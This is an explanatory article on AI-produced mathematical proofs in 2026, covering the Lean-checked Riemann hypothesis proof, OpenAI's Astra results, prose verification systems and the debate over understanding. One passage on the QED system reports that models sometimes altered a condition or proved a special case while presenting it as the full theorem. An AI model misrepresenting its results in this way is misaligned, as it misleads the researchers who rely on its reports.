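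*How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) divides the argument into three steps. The first step, which is the hard one, shows that certain weighted counts of primes, minus their expected size, stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε). This holds for any small ε and for all x in certain windows, which run from Y to Y^(3/2) for arbitrarily large Y.

The second step shows that a zero to the right of the line would break this bound. For example, with ε = 0.01 the bound is x^0.59, but a zero with real part 0.6 would force the weighted count above that somewhere in the windows. The same argument works for any real part above 1/2 if ε is small enough. The third step uses a symmetry of the zeta function. If s is a nontrivial zero, so is 1 − s, so a zero to the left of the line would have a partner to the right, which the second step rules out.

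Accounts differ on how long the work took. According to Torres's digest of the coverage, Quanta Magazine described months of repeated, expert-guided work and contrasted it with OpenAI's October release, in which most results came from one prompt. Alpöge's own timeline, as Mowshowitz gives it, covers just under six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. It starts with an OpenAI announcement about a determinant related to Stepanov's method, so the proof also built on another company's result. Alpöge had already been working with Claude on other mathematics, which may explain the longer figure.

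Either way, a number theorist chose the approach and steered an unreleased model for weeks. This is strong evidence of what a mathematician and a model can do together, but not of how often they would succeed on similar problems.

### Four questions about 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof only as code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. To judge whether the proof was right, people asked Buzzard's four questions about it instead of reading it.

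The formal statement was the easiest part because Mathlib already had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it. By this definition, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a Lean function must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one. Excluding 1 keeps this choice from affecting the hypothesis.

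The definition is two lines of code that anyone who knows Lean and number theory can read, so the main thing left to trust is Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Mathlib also contains a proof that this function equals the infinite sum wherever the sum converges, and that proof would fail if the definition were badly wrong.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files in the proof compiled without errors on the day of the announcement. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes that lists every step in the form that proof-checking kernels read.

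To confirm that the code proves the right theorem, members of the Lean community wrote a short file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Checks with Comparator and a second, independent tool showed that the statement of Alpöge's theorem is identical to the one in that file. Sutherland listed the axioms that the main theorems depend on and found only Lean's usual three.

The remaining risk is that a kernel bug let a faulty proof through, and a file this large gives a bug many chances to matter. Lean's official kernel accepted the proof, as did several independent kernels written in different programming languages. Two of the kernels, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is consistent. All the kernels checked an exported file that contains only data, so malicious code hidden in the Lean sources could not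 have interfered.

Some checks ran into problems, which makes the record more convincing. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not process the proof because they did not support one type of definition in it. A newer version of con-leche accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes on 64 threads. Another checker, lean4lean, reached its default limit on computation steps in five files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

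Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which finished on 21 November without errors. Both he and Sutherland ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so Claude helped test its own proof. But the results came from the kernels, not from Claude's judgment of the mathematics, and anyone with a large enough computer can run the kernels again.

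On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof were both correct. Ordinary peer review of a major proof can take years. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page prose draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that aims to prove the same generalised hypothesis. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it, and Mowshowitz writes that by Masullo's own account it is far from ready. The draft's readers had to check its reasoning for errors, which was not necessary for the Lean code.

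### A proof without an explanation

A mathematician can't learn from any of these checks why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whom Torres cites, expected the proof to hold up but thought it would take years to distil its ideas.

By 22 November Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide to the case of the zeta function with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Readers can follow the outline but still have to rely on Lean for the hardest part. Alpöge had expected others to simplify the argument quickly, and a shortened version of the Lean proof appeared on 25 November.

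Few people had expected a proof so soon. Mowshowitz reports that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still expected one in the 2040s in July, and around 2035 just before the announcement. Many of them rarely update their forecasts, so he assumes people really expected a proof somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026.

The surprise affects how to interpret the earlier successes. If AI systems attempt many famous problems, the ones they solve may be those that are easy for them, which nobody would have known beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that this explanation doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had singled it out for decades as the result to watch for. His reply is fair, since nobody picked the problem after seeing the outcome.

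### Other results from August to December

AI systems and people working with them also settled these questions:

- **23 August, complex structures on the six-dimensional sphere.** In 1947 Heinz Hopf asked whether one can describe the six-dimensional sphere consistently with complex coordinates, as one can the ordinary sphere. Alpöge posted a 108-page manuscript that an internal version of Claude had produced under his direction, with a construction that does so. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that Boris Alexeev then formalised the proof in Lean.
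- **26 October, quantum Yang–Mills theory.** This theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that the pure version, without matter, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, by Douglas, Gross and colleagues, but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.
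- **20 November, Navier–Stokes without an external force.** On the same day as the Riemann announcement, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof that a fluid can blow up by itself, which is the case that OpenAI's September proof had left open. It has about 600,000 lines of Lean. They had not yet released the numerical part of the proof when *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* appeared later that month.
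- **23 November, VP ≠ VNP.** The determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For large matrices, computers can calculate determinants quickly, but nobody knew a fast way to calculate permanents. Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The question dates from the late 1970s and is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, which is still open.
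- **24 November, linear programming.** A linear program asks for the best choice under constraints such as a budget, where every cost and limit is a simple sum. OpenAI released an efficient algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. Sophie Huiberts, who works on such algorithms, called this one of the two big open problems in optimisation in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. OpenAI resolved the other, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, on the same day by disproving it.
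- **4 December, the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.** An internal OpenAI model disproved it by constructing "exotic" spheres. These match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere if one allows continuous deformations, but not if the match must also be smooth. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, the model's main result has a proof in Lean. Grigori Perelman's theorem of the early 2000s concerned a different question, about three dimensions.

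### Thirty-two of the hundred most-discussed problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them, which gives a fixed set for comparing recent progress with earlier years. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four.

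The ranking measures how much people write about a problem, not how hard it is. Papers mention the Riemann hypothesis partly because so many theorems assume it. An equally hard problem with few consequences would rank low. But a ranking by mentions is still better than a list compiled from AI's successes.

Most of the AI results are not counterexamples, although a common explanation for the successes is that AI is mainly good at finding them. A program can often test a counterexample, and a model can try a great many candidates, as with the Jacobian map. But among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share in the October release, where 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples.

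These shares depend on what counts as a counterexample. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture gives arrangements of points that break Erdős's bound, so it would probably count as one. But measuring distances in a single arrangement couldn't confirm the disproof, because the conjecture is about what happens as the number of points grows without limit. The model had to prove a general statement about an infinite family of number fields, which is much closer to proving a theorem than to finding the Jacobian map.

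## Did formal statements make the difference?

Formal statements largely explain why people could trust so many AI proofs so quickly in 2026, but they explain much less about how AI systems found them. For most of the famous results, a model found an argument in prose and a Lean version came later.

A formal statement can help in three ways:

- It can be a target. The agent works on the Lean file itself and uses Lean's error messages to guide its search.
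- It can be a reward. The developer trains a model by reinforcing whatever led to proofs that Lean accepts.
- It can be a certificate. Somebody finds a proof by other means, and a Lean version then confirms it.

If formal statements help mainly by giving agents a target, agents that work in Lean should solve harder problems than agents that work in prose. If they help mainly by providing a reward in training, models trained on Lean proofs should do best, even when they later write prose. A certificate doesn't help anyone find a proof, but it saves experts from checking the proof line by line.

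### Ten results for about $2,000

The ten results that OpenAI released on 1 August 2026 are the clearest example of Lean as a certificate. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of Astra found the solutions, people prepared the manuscripts with the same model, and the model formalised each argument in Lean only after that. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the manuscripts ran to 249 pages and that the Lean files contained no `sorry`.

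| Subject | What Astra proved |
|---|---|
| Sphere packing | New upper limits on how densely equal spheres can fill high-dimensional space |
| Binary and spherical codes | Exponentially better limits on how many codewords can stay a given distance apart |
| Sofic groups | Some group is not sofic, meaning that finite permutations can't approximate it in the way Mikhail Gromov described in 1999 |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | False: certain groups can differ and still have the same von Neumann algebra, a system of operators built from the group |
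| Arithmetic circuits | A formula for the permanent of an n × n matrix needs a size of at least about n⁴/log n |
| Quantum parallel repetition | Two players' chance of winning many copies of a quantum game at once falls exponentially with the number of copies |
| Closest vector problem | Finding a grid point even roughly as close as the nearest one is computationally hard |
| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | The largest possible volume, in every dimension, of a convex body whose centre of mass is its only interior grid point |
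| Multicolour Ramsey numbers | A lower bound that grows faster than exponentially in the number of colours (Erdős problem 183) |
| Extremal graph theory | Answers to two conjectures about how many edges a graph can have while avoiding smaller graphs (Erdős problems 146 and 180) |

OpenAI estimated that finding all ten cost about $2,000, or $200 each, at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. At Astra's prices, the total would be about $4,000. Neither figure includes the manuscripts, the Lean versions or the failures. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success, though it hadn't spent much on each. OpenAI did not publish how many it had tried.

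The certificates still changed what experts had to do. Henry Yuen proved a weaker version of the quantum repetition theorem in 2016, and Astra's proof starts from his paper. He presumed Astra's proof was correct, partly because of the Lean version, and spent his time trying to understand it. He said the Lean proof gave him no understanding, and he complained that the write-up covered the routine set-up at length but introduced the crucial construction without explaining why anyone would think of it.

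Anthropic released a similar package that month. Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous bound of 41.6%. Two Anthropic mathematicians studied Claude's paper and wrote a short explanation for experts, and Claude also produced a formal proof. Anthropic did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

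### The dispute over credit

Lean can't check where an idea came from. Within days, mathematicians complained that two of OpenAI's ten results relied on recent work that the company had not properly acknowledged.

Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University objected to the sphere-packing paper, in which OpenAI had presented its use of the Mellin transform as the first new idea in the proof. In Miller (2026), *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, he points out that the idea already appears prominently in a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator, which OpenAI did not cite. A web search for the obvious keywords returned that paper first. He suggested that either OpenAI had been careless or its model had absorbed the literature so thoroughly that it could no longer trace its sources. He still called the result stunning. By 16 August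 he had received no reply from OpenAI.

The other complaint concerned the non-sofic group. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Astra's key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, argued that those papers contradicted OpenAI's original announcement, which said the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to credit the work properly in the paper, and blamed the company's publicity. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the proof "creative and at the same time elementary". OpenAI reworded its announcement and said it would make small updates to the paper.

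According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, some researchers also said Astra may have drawn on their unpublished work. Testing this would require access to the model's training data. The documented complaints are about credit and don't cast doubt on the theorems, but they suggest that broad knowledge of the literature contributed a lot to finding the proofs.

### Proofs found inside Lean

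Formal statements served as targets in several tests. AlphaProof Nexus and the agents that Adamczewski and Bloom tested had to fill in the gaps in a Lean file. They resolved many little-known conjectures and a few harder ones, such as Erdős problem 1, so agents can find new mathematics this way.

It is harder to show that working in Lean helped the agents. In Kung and colleagues' olympiad tests, Lean's error messages mainly helped Gemini write correct Lean code, which an agent working in prose doesn't have to do.

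The Riemann hypothesis is also evidence that a formal statement is not enough. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) report in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* that they added the theory of the zeta function and a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib. They submitted the paper in March 2025, so anyone could have set an agent to work on the statement at least 20 months before Alpöge announced his proof. The breakthrough came when a number theorist supplied an approach and worked through it with a much stronger model.

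Lean probably did more than certify the result in that project, though. Maier reports that the code contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments, and that nobody, including Alpöge, can explain the whole argument. A checker that accepted one faulty lemma in 100,000 would leave about eight errors in a proof of that size, and any of them might be fatal. Without a proof assistant, Alpöge and Claude would have had little reason to trust the proof. It is unclear how much Lean's feedback also helped them find it.

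| Results | How the proof came about | Role that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | Prose first, Lean later | Certificate |
| Jacobian conjecture | A formula that people can check by hand | Certificate, but hardly needed |
| OpenAI's ten results | Found, written up, then formalised | Certificate |
| Nexus, OEIS Open and FrontierMath Erdős | Found while working on a Lean file | Target and certificate |
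| Riemann hypothesis | Expert guidance, with the full proof only in Lean | Certificate, and probably a target for the lemmas |

### Formal proofs as training

The evidence about rewards is mostly indirect, because OpenAI and Anthropic disclose little about how they train their models. Much like Wei, Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, argues that AI became good at mathematics early because mathematical answers are easy to check. He adds that AI companies have paid mathematicians to write out their reasoning, which models also learn from.

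This may well be right, but it doesn't depend on Lean. A developer can check a numerical answer against a key, or have another model grade a prose proof. In July 2025 an experimental general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language. AlphaProof, which was trained with feedback from Lean, failed on the Erdős problems that a general model solved, although it wasn't running at full strength. This comparison doesn't support the idea that Lean rewards were the main cause.

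### Agents that work in prose

Several agents have succeeded on research problems without formal statements, which suggests that such statements are not essential. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes four open-source systems, three that write proofs and one that checks them.

Rethlas has two agents, which act as author and referee. The author writes a complete proof in prose. The referee, which sees the proof but not the reasoning behind it, lists errors and gaps, and the process repeats until the referee finds none. The author can search Matlas, a database of theorems, but only in alternate rounds, so that it also has to work without it. In *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, Rethlas used a published theorem it found through this search to answer a question that the algebraist D. D. Anderson posed in 2014. Another agent, Archon, then formalised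 the proof.

*Danus* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system modeled on a research group, in which a main agent plans the work and three to nine copies of Rethlas's author agent try to prove small claims in parallel. When a verifier accepts a claim, the system adds it to a shared "fact graph", which records the earlier claims each claim depends on. If someone later finds a mistake, the system removes the faulty claim and everything that relies on it.

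In one run, Danus had to extend a notion from geometry to matroids, which are abstract models of independence. It took about five days and proved 3,157 claims, and the final theorem depended on 499 of them. GPT-5.5 Pro alone made no progress, and three attempts by Rethlas failed. A mathematician had already solved the problem but delayed posting the solution, so Danus could not have copied it.

Pharos is a version of Danus for stronger models. Its workers spend one or two hours on each claim instead of about ten minutes, and the main agent records possible approaches and what blocked each one. With GPT-6 Astra, Pharos found a new algebraic proof of a criterion that implies the Hartshorne conjecture, which mathematicians proved long ago by other methods. The proof took almost 20 hours without human help and used only 4 of the 273 verified claims. With hints from experts at the start, it took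 under 12 hours. Astra alone had failed in the web interface despite many rounds of expert guidance.

These comparisons favour the systems because their developers selected the examples and because a group of agents that runs for days uses far more computing than a chat session. It is unclear whether the design or the extra computing made the difference, but the comparisons still show that an agent can solve research problems without Lean.

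### How reliable is a prose check?

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) designed the verification system, OSVerify, for people who have many AI proofs and little time to read them (*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*). It is meant to reject as many wrong proofs as possible while rejecting at most a small share of correct ones.

OSVerify uses one model to divide a proof into pieces and look for possible errors in each piece, with the whole proof still in view. For each possible error, a second model judges 16 times whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. OSVerify rejects the proof if that model judges any one error serious in enough of those attempts.

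Confirming a particular error should be easier than finding one, and Nie and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-120b on proofs from First Proof. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged one proposed error at a time.

The table gives the share of wrong proofs that each method rejected when it could reject at most 5% of the correct ones. All the methods used the same model.

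| Method | Putnam competition | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall judgment | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| 16 overall judgments, by vote | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| OSVerify | 70% | 85% | 58% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 90% | 83% | 62% |

A zero means the method could stay within the 5% limit only by accepting every proof. Extra votes hardly helped. On First Proof, 64 overall judgments rejected no more wrong proofs than 16.

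Even the best result on research problems is far from Lean's. Suppose that 3% of an agent's attempts are correct, and that the trained OSVerify rejects 62% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. An expert would have to read about 14 accepted proofs to find a correct one, or about 23 with the 16-vote method. If only 0.3% of attempts were correct, the expert would have to read about 130 with the trained OSVerify.

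Nie and colleagues used weak models on purpose, to imitate problems beyond a model's ability. Prose checkers built on stronger models have done much better:

- Liu and colleagues report almost no cases in which Danus's verifier accepted a wrong claim. The exceptions involved skipped steps or mistakes in a paper that the proof cited.
- An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, tested another multi-agent system on 18 research projects, and it solved five. Its verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed with all 17. The true share of bad proofs among those it accepts could still be as high as about 16%, or higher if many of the 17 were versions of the same proof.
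- Nie and colleagues combined Rethlas with OSVerify and proved three open statements in relative Langlands duality, a theory that links number theory with ideas from physics. Experts confirmed the proofs, and nobody used a proof assistant.

Stronger models still miss errors. Twelve rounds of AI review found nothing wrong with a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, which had been open for more than 50 years, but OSVerify found a mistake that affected three places. It also checked eleven of OpenAI's preprints and found mistakes in every one that OpenAI's own models had overlooked. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions still held after the corrections. Lean would have caught any such mistake in an argument that it checked.

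Some other weaknesses of prose proofs come from the lack of an exact statement to prove. An and colleagues found that models sometimes changed a condition or proved a special case while presenting it as the full theorem, so QED compares the problem statement word by word. Joining correct claims into a paper can also introduce errors in how they fit together, so Danus sends the whole paper back to the verifier. Lean catches both kinds of error automatically, once somebody has checked the formal statement.

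### Models, computing, knowledge and guidance

OpenAI's ten results came from a new model, Astra, but the model's strength may not fully explain them. Alpöge gave the same problems to Claude Fable, with no internet access and only a generic prompt. It solved five of them within a day, according to thezvi, and only its proof of Ehrhart's conjecture was essentially the same as Astra's. Elliot Glazer, a mathematician, took this as evidence that Astra was not a great leap beyond GPT-5.6 Sol, and that OpenAI had made a concerted effort to find problems its model could solve. Gary Marcus complained that OpenAI had no control group.

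Alpöge's test was not a fair control either, because he knew that an AI had just solved all ten problems. By contrast, Fable failed on every problem in FrontierMath Erdős. Those problems were probably harder, and Fable also had to write its proofs in Lean within a fixed budget, so we can't separate the effect of Lean from that of difficulty or budget.

Better models did matter. Yuen tried GPT-5.5 on the quantum repetition problem a month before OpenAI's announcement, and it made little progress, but Astra and Fable both solved the problem. More computing seems to matter most for long arguments, such as the one from Danus's five-day run. It can't explain the ten August results, which were cheap.

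Wide knowledge of the literature probably helped with many of these proofs. Yuen thought the techniques in Astra's proof were probably known "in some collective fashion" to operator theorists and functional analysts, though apparently nobody had applied them to his problem. A model trained on papers from all the relevant fields can make such connections. Since access to papers during the run didn't help in Adamczewski's test, this advantage may come mainly from training.

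Expert guidance was important for the Riemann hypothesis, much less important for OpenAI's ten results, and absent from the controlled tests. No single explanation fits every success, but the evidence is strongest for better models and a fortunate choice of problems. The same kind of loop, with or without Lean, does far better when the model improves or the problems are easier.

### Do successes cluster where Mathlib is strong?

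If Lean were the main cause of AI's success, AI should do best in the fields that Mathlib covers well. The results found inside Lean fit this pattern, but that is because the tests consist mostly of number theory and combinatorics.

The successes in prose cover a much wider range of fields. OpenAI's ten results include operator algebras, quantum information and group theory. Rethlas, Danus and Pharos have solved problems in algebraic geometry, a field with few statements in Formal Conjectures, and other AI results concern complex geometry and four-dimensional topology. A proper test would sort a fixed list of open problems, such as djbinder's, by how much of each field Mathlib contains, and compare the share that AI has resolved. But the wide spread of results already makes it unlikely that Mathlib's coverage determined which famous problems AI has solved.

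### An experiment that would separate the causes

A good experiment would start with a fixed list of open problems, each stated in both prose and Lean. The same model would attempt every problem with the same budget under three conditions:

1. It works in prose and has no proof assistant.
2. It works however it likes and may use Lean during the search, but can deliver a prose proof.
3. It has to deliver a Lean proof.

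The testers should formalise the prose proofs afterwards, under a separate budget, so that the proofs from all three conditions meet the same standard of correctness. Comparing the first two conditions would measure how much Lean's feedback helps the search, and comparing the last two would measure how much having to write everything in Lean hinders it. Repeating the test with an older model, a larger budget, access to papers or an expert's hints would test the other explanations.

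The list of problems would have to be long. If Lean's feedback raised the success rate from 3% to 6%, an experiment would need about 750 problems per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. At $300 per attempt, that would cost $225,000 per condition. The 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős are far too few. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% on easier problems would take about 350 per condition, so OEIS Open is large enough, but the result might not apply to harder problems. Using the same problems under every condition would reduce these numbers somewhat.

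Measuring the effect of rewards would require a different experiment. A developer would train two copies of one model with the same amount of computing, rewarding one for proofs that Lean accepts and the other according to a model's grades of its prose proofs. The developer would then test both on the same new problems in prose and in Lean. Only a few companies could afford this with a frontier model, but a university group could try it with a small open one.

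## Does success in mathematics carry over to work without exact statements?

A formal statement covers only part of mathematics. Somebody also has to choose the question, find the definitions needed to state it, and explain the answer. A proof assistant can't judge this work, and most other professions consist largely of similar work. AI has sped up discovery in at least one field without formal statements, the search for security flaws in software. Its effect is harder to determine in fields where nobody can easily check an answer, because progress there is also hard to measure.

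### Before the statement exists

David Bessis, a former research mathematician, gives an example from his own work in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026). He considers his second-best result to be Theorem 0.5 of a paper he never submitted to a journal. The paper generalises Garside theory, a small branch of algebra. The proof takes only a few pages, and he knew as soon as he thought of the theorem that it was true and would be easy to prove. Writing down the exact statement was easy too. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it simple to express.

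Other mathematicians took up the definitions, which appeared in a 700-page book. David Bessis used one of them to prove a well-known conjecture in his field, and the proof made his reputation. He calls the David who proved the conjecture a "social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions.

An agent given Theorem 0.5 as a Lean file would start after the difficult part was over, and the theorem would count as an easy problem on a benchmark. This is one mathematician's account of his own work, and he adds that research isn't always like that. But tests based on formal statements can't measure the kind of research he describes.

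Agents do find some statements by themselves. In the run on Erdős problem 125, the model had to come up with the two lemmas that made the proof work. Such lemmas can be tested against a fixed theorem, since a good one is provable and helps prove the theorem. A new definition has no such test, and its value becomes clear when other people find uses for it, which can take years. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, lists generating conjectures and concepts among its five priorities for the field.

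Daniel Litt, who now expects to lose his bet about AI-written papers, uses a thought experiment to distinguish mathematics from proving theorems. A computer could list theorems forever by applying the rules of logic to the axioms, without regard to what the theorems mean. It could also "pose" open problems by listing every possible proposition in alphabetical order. Nobody would want either list, so part of the value of mathematics must come from choosing which statements deserve attention.

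In the same essay, *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), Litt writes that AI systems are arguably still worse than people at building theories, asking questions and explaining. But he advises universities not to reorganise around these skills, because models improve much faster than universities adapt.

### After the proof

On 11 September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that language models can now solve major problems in many fields, but they object that AI companies treat these problems as a benchmark. For mathematicians, they write, solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

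The signatories say the proxy used to work because anyone who solved a famous problem almost certainly had new insights. Other mathematicians then studied these insights for years, through talks, discussions and simplified proofs, until ideally a student could learn the result from a textbook. When a company rushes to announce a proof, there is no time to isolate the new methods or cite earlier work. The signatories worry that a flood of true-or-false answers could destroy "fertile ground" for new ideas, and that mathematicians would stop sharing ideas with each other.

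Tao had given an example on Mastodon eight days earlier. The Navier–Stokes problem has little direct practical importance, because computer simulations of fluids are already a mature tool. Until recently he had thought that AI might both solve it and lay the groundwork for further progress. By September he thought it increasingly realistic that a mostly AI-generated solution would spoil the problem as a source of further advances. OpenAI announced its proof for the case with an external force five days after his post.

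Results announced in November show how much proofs can differ in this respect. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed three AI-assisted results, starting with the one that people had "digested" most:

1. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu wrote a readable proof that a fluid without viscosity, which the Euler equations describe, can blow up with no external force.
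2. Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof for the Navier–Stokes equations is technically readable, and its strategy is broadly clear. A computer finds an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and rigorous estimates then turn it into an exact one. Experts had expected that this route might work. The paper still needs a proper rewrite.
3. The proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis existed only in Lean. Tao expected that understanding it would take some time, though it would help that mathematicians could ask its human author.

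All three have Lean proofs, and Lean's kernel accepts them all. The differences Tao describes are in what people can learn from each proof, which no formal statement records.

### Can understanding come later?

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully absorbed. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can master. He writes that it may take many mathematicians to interpret a machine's proof, as it does for some human proofs. He thinks that having to interpret machine proofs may even make people consider more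 carefully what is worth understanding.

The record so far partly supports him. Nine mathematicians explained the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, and Bloom found a more natural version of Astra's argument for Erdős problem 1. But the written guide to the Riemann proof still leaves the hardest part to Lean. Mathematicians seem to understand a proof quickly when it is short enough to read, but nobody yet knows how long it will take them to understand one with 17 million lines.

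Nguyen also calls understanding something of a luxury, since a true theorem can be useful even if no one knows why it holds. Henry Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, rejects this separation of usefulness from understanding. He thinks people who lack the relevant understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they can't simply hand mathematicians a question and collect the answer. This objection is stronger than the appeal to curiosity, and it applies equally to a company ordering software or a patient describing symptoms to a doctor, because someone who understands the subject has to turn a vague need into the right question.

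Mathematicians don't all agree that understanding is the goal. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, describes a spectrum from those who value understanding as a means to solving problems to those who value solving problems as a means to understanding. He places himself at the problem-solving end and didn't want to tell others there that their temperament was wrong. He does agree that people learn from trying. At about 11 he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but the attempt taught him how differences between successive powers behave, which made later lessons much easier.

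Much of the trouble comes from how universities reward mathematicians. M. Levent Doğan, whose reply appears beside Nguyen's, finds it strange to spend decades rewarding people for how many papers they produce and then blame machines for producing them efficiently. In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026) proposes giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation" comparable to what a new proof has traditionally earned.

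Mark Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, says that moving the goalposts is part of a mathematician's job. All true theorems are equally true, so their importance comes from the value people give them. He writes that if somebody invented alchemy, nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating when the price of gold collapsed. He allows that AI might help explore and evaluate questions, but insists that a machine can't decide what matters to people. His argument is about who should choose the goals of research, so it would still apply if AI became better than mathematicians at proposing them.

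### Two predictions about other work

If exact goals and automatic checks produced the gains in mathematics, work that lacks them should lag behind, as Wei's rule about verification implies. This is why Marcus saw success in mathematics as weak evidence about cancer research. An AI company can reward a model for correct proofs millions of times, but it can't do this for good marriage counselling or wise foreign policy, because people disagree about whether these have succeeded and wait years to judge them.

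The opposing view is that models became more capable in general and that mathematics was only one of the first fields where this showed. Gowers's group in Cambridge tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people prove them, and language models then proved such theorems without any of the group's insights. A method that needed no special theory of mathematical thinking might not need a special theory of medicine or law either.

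The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has moved towards this view. In April 2025 he asked why models that had memorised nearly every known fact had not made a single discovery. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he cited the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason to expect AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

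Gowers's experience doesn't settle the matter, because a general method still needs something to learn from. Language models may not have needed a theory of how people prove theorems, but they may still have depended on millions of problems with checkable answers. The disagreement is about whether a model that practises on checkable tasks also gets better at other tasks. Both sides expect fast progress where checking is easy, so only results from fields where it is hard can show which side is right.

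### Security flaws, theorems and faster programs

In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined whether the pace of public discoveries changed around January 2026. It counted discoveries whether or not anyone credited AI. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

The clearest acceleration was in security flaws, errors in software that an attacker could exploit:

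| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 26 |

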